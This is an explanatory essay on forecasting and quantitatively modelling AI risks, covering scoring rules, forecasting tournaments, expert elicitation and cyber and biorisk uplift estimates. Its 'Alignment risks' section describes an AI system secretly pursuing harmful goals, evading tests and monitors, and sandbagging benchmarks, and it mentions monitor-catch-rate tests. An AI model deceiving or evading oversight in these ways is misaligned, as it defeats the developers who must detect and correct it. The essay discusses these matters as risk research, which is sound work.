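An analyst can score a forecast against what happens. If a security chief puts the chance of a data leak costing over $1 million next year at 30%, the leak will either happen or not. After enough forecasts like this, the analyst can check whether the events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. If she instead gives data leaks 20 points out of a budget of 100, she has stated a priority, which later events can't prove right or wrong.

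Scoring forecasts gives respondents a reason to think harder and gives readers a reason to trust some respondents more than others. But it works worst for events that are rare or decades away, which include many of the AI risks that people most want to compare.

### From a worry to a question

No one could check an answer to "How worried are you about AI and cybercrime?" A forecast question needs an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for determining the outcome. The two examples below use illustrative thresholds.

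| | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI will make fraud and hacking much worse | AI systems will escape human control |
| Event | Losses from cyber-enabled crime | An AI system copies itself and avoids shutdown |
| Threshold | At least $70 billion in a year | Does both in a test, without human help |
| Deadline | End of 2031 | End of 2030 |
| Source | The FBI's figure for reported losses | A published finding by METR or a similar evaluation group |

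The security question adapts one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The FBI reported losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

Each question covers only part of the worry behind it. The FBI's figure includes crimes that involve no AI, and it rises when more victims report their losses. A "no" on the alignment question could mean that AI systems lack the abilities, or that nobody ran the right test. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on an earlier version of this question couldn't tell whether the test was as easy as starting a new copy when someone switches off the old one, or as hard as breaking into secured computing clusters.

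Small details of wording can change how a forecast is scored. The institute also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release.

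### Why honest answers get the best expected score

The most common grade for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise, the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore:

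p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on p. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by stating their true belief. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable give forecasters a better score for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed a risk had a 30% chance of occurring would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 30% and only 0.30 by saying 0%. Forecasters would therefore report 0% for every risk they thought unlikely.

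The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 50% to the outcome loses 0.69, and someone who gave it 1% loses 4.6.

### Why rare events barely affect a forecaster's record

The next table shows how much a wrong answer adds to the expected penalty under each rule.

| True chance | Stated chance | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
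|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0216 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

The Brier score penalizes an error of ten percentage points on an ordinary question over 120 times as much as a forecast of 1% for a catastrophe whose true probability is 0.1%. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every disaster on the list.

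For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions. It penalizes the tenfold error about a third as much as the ordinary one, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

A better scoring formula can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. It would take about 330 such questions with no disasters to reach 20 to 1.

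Karger and colleagues argue against penalizing underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which some people favor because ignoring a real threat could lead to far more deaths than preparing for a false one. They say that forecasters facing such a penalty would stop reporting what they believe, and that policymakers should weigh the two kinds of error themselves after receiving honest forecasts. This seems right for a survey that compares risks, because if forecasters inflated their answers by different amounts for different risks, nobody could recover their true ranking of the risks.

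A more basic objection is that a single probability hides ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side that you have seen and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Reporting both numbers is more honest than choosing one in between. But if every AI risk gets a range that wide, most of the ranges will overlap, and the forecasts will again fail to separate the risks.

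### The largest tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute tried scored forecasting on extreme risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose public survey got very different answers in percentages than in odds. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war developed forecasts and written explanations over four stages, with help from a team. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

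Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
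| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. Recruitment may explain some of the gap. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If less worried experts were more likely to leave, the remaining group would overstate expert concern.

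Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, although they could earn money by persuading others. In the tournament's journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

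Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. These accounts suggest that the format made persuasion difficult, so the tournament leaves open whether argument can bring the two sides together.

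### What the first results showed

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
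| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI but no more accurate overall. Across all subjects, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends, although taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

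An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, also found that forecasters underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. AI specialists' forecasts may therefore deserve more weight on questions about AI's near-term abilities.

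The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-term risk estimates and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. But the result gives no reason to settle the dispute by giving more weight to the better forecasters' risk estimates.

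Faster progress might still have raised the superforecasters' estimates of the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, which Hadshar reports as a more than fourfold increase, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. But the second question, as quoted, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and superforecasters as a group had already put extinction from any cause at 1%. Some or all of the increase may come from that change in wording.

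### Looking for early signs

If the outcome is decades away, organisers can ask about events that should happen before it. Karger and colleagues propose clusters of early warning signs, each strongly related to the long-run risk but only weakly related to the other signs, so that each one adds new information.

Organisers can ask for two conditional forecasts to find out how much an event would change someone's estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that an evaluator will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 22% if that happened and lower it to 6% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. A question that would leave her estimate at 10% whatever the answer is useless for this purpose.

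The Forecasting Research Institute used such questions, which it calls cruxes, to study the disagreement the tournament had left unresolved. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about it. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

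The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to be the main cause either, since one of the best cruxes, whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities by 2030, should close only about 5% of the gap once resolved.

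The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. If a survey chose its early signs from only one group's list, the other group might not change their views whatever happened.

They agreed much more when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. These estimates differ by a factor of about 1.3, compared with about 170 for their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The groups still disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics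 and 2045 for the concerned group.

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed with each other, so they were not a representative sample of expert opinion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped find the concerned participants. The study is better evidence about why such disagreements last than about how common they are.

### Asking what would happen if

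Conditional questions can also compare possible futures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's three-year series of monthly surveys, which include many of these questions. The panel has 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, they made separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

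| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |

Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold.

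It would be a mistake to attribute these differences to faster progress alone. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain this mistake using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Someone who imagines rapid AI progress may likewise imagine a race between states and weak regulation, either of which would raise the risk on its own.

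Their remedy is to have forecasters assume that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same at first. This gives a cleaner estimate, but it can't be scored, because nobody can observe the same world with and without the policy. Even an ordinary conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so if AI progress turns out to be rapid, forecasts that assumed slow progress can't be scored.

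Repeating a question can also show whether people revise their views as evidence arrives, though not whether they revise them in the right direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of its panel survey, the first to repeat a question from the opening survey in summer 2025. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

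### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring can grade forecasts that can't be checked against real outcomes. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to look for the true answer, since the others should reach it too.

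Forecasters can win a prize for matching answers without doing serious research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and receive a prize if their answers match. All three could research the question carefully and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all copied a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or all said zero. The researchers suggest including at least one person whom everybody knows to be diligent, which makes the lazy answers risky.

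Their experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. A random third could win prizes for accuracy, another third for coming close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. In an analysis that included each person's whole range of possible outcomes, rewarding accuracy did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

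The researchers then had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimate US deaths from COVID-19 under thirteen policies or combinations of policies. The teams' forecasts converged and could be used to rank the policies by lives saved. A risk survey needs the same people to judge every item on a list in the same unit, and few other studies come as close to doing that.

Reciprocal scoring is harder to use for AI catastrophes. People predicting next month's oil price can look up the current one, and their errors are at least partly independent, but people predicting extinction may all rely on the same few arguments. If they share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for repeating it, and someone with better but little-known information gets the best score by leaving it out of their forecast. Large teams can reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an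 independent 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave much lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of experts, just five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may reflect familiarity more than insight. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

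People who use this method can also mistake a forecast that 30% of experts will choose a scenario for a 30% chance that the scenario will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on the expert panel and *Introducing LEAP* after an error involving a survey question that asked respondents to predict others' answers came to light.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method in which experts, before judging the risks, estimate quantities from their own field that the organisers can check. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

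If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, the truth should fall below the expert's lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values about nine times, between the middle and highest about nine times, and above the highest about once. The calibration score is the probability, calculated with a statistical test, that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about 0.000001.

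Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organisers then weight each expert by the product when they combine the answers to the real questions. If the two experts' ranges are about equally narrow, the first expert gets nearly all the weight.

Such severe scoring helps guard against overconfidence, but with few test questions, one or two people can get most of the weight by luck, and their personal priorities then become the panel's. Suitable questions are also hard to find. Experts could estimate next year's cybercrime losses or benchmark scores, but the tournament's results give little reason to think that skill at these carries over to catastrophes. And 20 questions about 5% tails can't show whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

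### Do forecasts separate risks or forecasters?

Forecasts clearly separate broad threats. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 range from 0.0018% for natural pathogens to 0.38% for AI, a factor of more than 200. No five-point scale could record such a difference. But the answers also depend heavily on who gives them. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement supplies the nuclear experts' median, which allows this comparison:

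| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI's figure divided by nuclear's | 5.1 | 5.5 | |

Both groups put AI about five times as high as nuclear weapons, although their estimates for the same risk differ by a factor of seven or eight. They disagree about how dangerous the world is, much like respondents who use different parts of a rating scale, and this disagreement cancels out when the two risks are compared. The institute also found that individuals who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats.

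Not everyone agrees on the ratio. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, a ratio of 100. He also thought engineered pathogens over 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord defines existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order of the two risks.

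The threshold can also reverse the ranking. For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters estimated a 4% probability for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Even so, when participants divided an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share, presumably because they thought it was underfunded.

All of these comparisons treat AI as a single risk, but the ninth wave of the expert panel also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.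 These answers roughly rank AI risks, but only by how likely each is to cross a fairly low threshold, not by how much damage it could do.

The forecasters' estimates were also far lower than those in the 2026 Delphi study, whose panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by that year were 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap must come from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society as a catastrophe, whereas the tournament required the deaths of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

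Differences in definition may not fully explain the gap between the two panels. The expert panel thought that if a major AI-driven event occurred, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies roughly a 15% chance by then, for all AI risks together and with a threshold of only 50 deaths. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure to one risk alone. However, its participants could count losses from many incidents, as well as harms that have no price. The study also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median. Dividing 100 points among five levels may also have raised the answers.

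To measure how far forecasts separate specific AI risks, organisers would have to ask the same people about every risk, using the same threshold and deadline, such as $1 billion in losses from a single incident by the end of 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and a $1 billion threshold should be low enough for some of the events to happen in time to score the forecasts. The resulting ranking would apply to billion-dollar incidents, and the ranking for the worst disasters could be different, as with AI and nuclear weapons.

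## Breaking a risk into steps that experts can estimate

Someone who gives a billion-dollar AI incident a 20% chance has to judge all at once how many people will try to cause one, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. With a risk model, experts estimate each of these separately, and the model combines the estimates. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and several research groups have recently built such models for AI. The results are in units such as dollars or deaths per year. A Hoover Institution report on the method argues that the usual qualitative approach doesn't allow a rational comparison of risks.

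*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors to model the deliberate misuse of AI. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An attack usually has several stages, and its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance, given that the earlier stages succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent routes through one stage, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Experts then estimate each factor again for attackers who have an AI system of a given ability. Researchers call the increase uplift.

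### An example with ranges

This invented model covers ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays.

| Factor | Without AI | 90% range | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10–40 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 25–100 | 100 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 5–20% | 15% |
| Chance of completing the attack once inside | 20% | 10–40% | 20% |
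| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.1–10 million | $1 million |

Without AI, the central estimates give 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and a loss of $20 million a year. With AI, they give 3,000 attempts, 90 successes and a loss of $90 million. The loss is 4.5 times as large, although none of the five inputs more than doubles.

Multiplying the lowest values for the case without AI gives $125,000, and multiplying the highest gives $3.2 billion. That range is too wide unless the errors are correlated, because five independent estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. Analysts therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. If the factors are independent and lognormal, so that half the central value is as plausible as double, the simulated losses have a median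 of $20 million, and 90% of them lie between $1.4 million and $290 million.

Their mean is $76 million, almost four times the median, because a few very large draws raise it. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, here 1.63. Loss per success contributes almost three quarters of σ², so better data on losses would narrow the range far more than a better count of criminal groups.

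This can change a ranking. A second risk with a median loss of $40 million and a 90% range of $20 million to $80 million has a mean of only $44 million. It ranks above ransomware by median but below it by mean, and the mean measures expected harm.

### Estimate, discuss, revise

SaferAI questions experts with the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

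1. Each expert works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. The experts see each other's answers and discuss their reasons. They share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but don't have to agree.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimates.
4. The analysts combine the revised estimates mathematically.

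For the last step, SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random for each run and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. An expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one stage may expect the same at the next, and drawing all the values from one person preserves that link.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on a single stage, the creation and deployment of working malware. They wanted to connect that stage to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts supposed that a given puzzle was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and estimated a criminal group's chance of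 success with that system. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They estimated a 30–35% chance with the models available at the time and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task.

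Discussion reduced some disagreements and widened others. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first answered 75%, while everyone else answered between 25% and 35%. After discussion, that expert lowered the answer to 30%. But the experts had split into two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same material. One group thought that an AI system able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought real malware development was too messy for puzzle-solving to matter much. On the fourth puzzle, the first group's answers moved from 40–60% to 55–60%, and the second group's from 32–35% to 33%. Answers within each group converged, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If all of these experts had been in one room, the panel might have reported much more agreement.

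### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine of the 43 human experts approached made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each estimate. Even with this method, one expert gave identical answers for a factor at all five levels, much as tired respondents do on a rating scale.

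For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts. These simulated answers suggested that the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven scenarios. Expected losses seemed to fall in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but the simulated experts' narrow ranges explain part of this. For quantities such as losses, SaferAI fits a curve with this mean:

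mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the most likely loss is $1 million and the limits are $0.1 million and $10 million, the mean loss is $2.35 million. Narrowing the limits to $0.5 million and $1.5 million lowers the mean to $1 million, even though the most likely loss is the same. The simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges in this way, so AI could appear to reduce a risk when only the range had changed.

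On the one scenario that both groups judged, the human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their mean lay above the middle half of the simulated losses, as in the invented example. The human experts never compared two scenarios, so the study can't show how far apart experts would place different cyber risks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers but think they can help set priorities. That seems optimistic for ranking the nine scenarios, because the ranking would rest almost entirely on simulated opinion.

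Other groups are building similar models. For example, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, as SaferAI does. These are diagrams of which factors depend on which, so that a change in one carries through to the rest.

### Comparing the models with direct forecasts and a trial

Researchers can check a model's total against experts' direct estimates of the same outcome. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a six-factor model of epidemics started by lone attackers, from the number of people with the means to the number of deaths. In the model, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI removed two of the main technical barriers and nobody added safeguards. The 90% ranges, 0.02–1.4% and 0.15–13%, overlap widely. Six subject experts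 and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the overall chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rather than the chance of each stage leading to it. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

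A later trial tested how far such a score applies to laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with internet access only and some with AI as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
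|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on a test and overestimated its practical help to novices. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that researchers can measure a single stage of a catastrophe they can't measure as a whole.

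The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. If the probabilities of the steps were simply multiplied, a fivefold increase in one would raise the total fivefold, but the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One likely reason is that the question also counted laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices' skills.

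In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated the risk from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, both step by step and directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each wave. In a scenario where AI gave many more hackers a rare and powerful skill, their model implied $1 billion to $10 billion of extra damage a year, while direct estimates put the risk at three to five times its former level. The researchers and respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing states would be to launch an attack, so errors in the parts may have offset each other. Respondents had also read a draft of the report, which may have brought the two groups' totals closer.

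### From a list of risks to a list of actions

Once a model exists, analysts can run it again with a safeguard in place:

harm avoided per dollar = (expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it) / cost

In the ransomware example, the expected loss with AI is about $340 million if the uncertainties stay proportionally the same. The next table adds a smaller hypothetical risk, invoice fraud, with an expected loss of $40 million.

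| Safeguard | Effect | Loss avoided | Cost | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment checks against invoice fraud | Cut successes by three quarters | $30 million | $5 million | $6.00 |
| Stronger logins against ransomware | Cut the chance of getting in by a fifth | $68 million | $30 million | $2.27 |
| Backups against ransomware | Halve the loss per success | $170 million | $100 million | $1.70 |

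Ransomware is by far the larger risk, but the payment checks should come first. The list also changes as money is spent, because once stronger logins have reduced the ransomware loss to $272 million, backups avoid only $136 million, or $1.36 per dollar spent.

Comparing two safeguards against the same risk is easier than comparing two risks, because the factors that neither safeguard affects cancel out. If stronger logins cut an attacker's chance of getting in by a fifth, they also cut the expected loss by a fifth, whether a successful attack costs $100,000 or $10 million. But to compare stronger logins with payment checks, which address a different risk, analysts still need the expected loss from each risk in dollars.

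The Forecasting Research Institute collected the kind of estimates this calculation needs. In a scenario where AI gave many non-experts dangerous laboratory skills, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. If each epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, this reduction of 0.85 percentage points would mean at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. At a hypothetical cost of $1 billion a year for both measures, that would be at most $1.2 million per death avoided. Because the estimate covers both measures together, it can't be used to tell which one prevents more deaths per dollar. Medians also reflect little of how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

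Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces a risk can be as uncertain as estimates of the risk itself. Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies, keeping models proprietary with safeguards and giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. The median respondents expected both policies to reduce the danger from worms compared with an unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

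### Alignment risks

SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control over AI as well as misuse. To model an AI system that secretly works against its developers, analysts might list five stages: training gives the system harmful goals, tests fail to reveal them, the system gains enough access to act, monitoring fails, and serious harm follows. Some researchers would object to the first stage, because a system could do great harm without stable goals. Others would say that a system clever enough to hide its goals during tests would almost certainly evade monitoring too.

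Moderate disagreements about the stages produce a large disagreement about the total probability. An expert who gives each of the five stages a 50% chance arrives at 3%, while one who gives each stage 80% arrives at 33%. There is no record of past cases to show which estimate is closer. The risk also doesn't exist without AI, so analysts have no baseline for measuring uplift. Counting attempts doesn't help much either, because a thousand copies of one model may all share the same flaw.

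Benchmarks are weaker evidence here too, because a system might deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). Every risk model based on its scores would then underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such underestimation, whether from sandbagging or poor testing, to outweigh any other input.

The method is more useful for stages that developers can test. They can instruct an AI system to slip a harmful change past a monitor and count how often the monitor catches it. If one monitor catches 90% of attempts and another catches 60%, the first is better regardless of how likely a real attempt is, provided that real attempts resemble the tests. But nobody can decide from catch rates alone whether loss of control deserves more money than ransomware, because that also depends on the probability of the first stage.

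### Objections and replies

Analysts can only add up the routes to disaster that they have thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of risk analysis for advanced AI, because people tend to infer future dangers from past ones. Modellers can add an allowance for unlisted routes. If the listed routes give a 3% chance of catastrophe and the unlisted ones an independent 5%, the total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%, most of it from the allowance, which is a guess. SaferAI sets the allowance to zero for simplicity. That probably understates new kinds of risk more than familiar ones, which would distort a ranking. Carpenter and colleagues propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically before estimating their likelihood and damage.

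Multiplication can also compound errors. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and harm per success were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. Independent errors partly cancel, though, and experts often find narrow questions easier to answer. But simple models treat the factors as fixed, whereas criminals launch more attacks when attacks pay well, and companies improve their defences after heavy losses. Experts who estimate the total directly can account for these reactions, so it is unclear which approach is more accurate.

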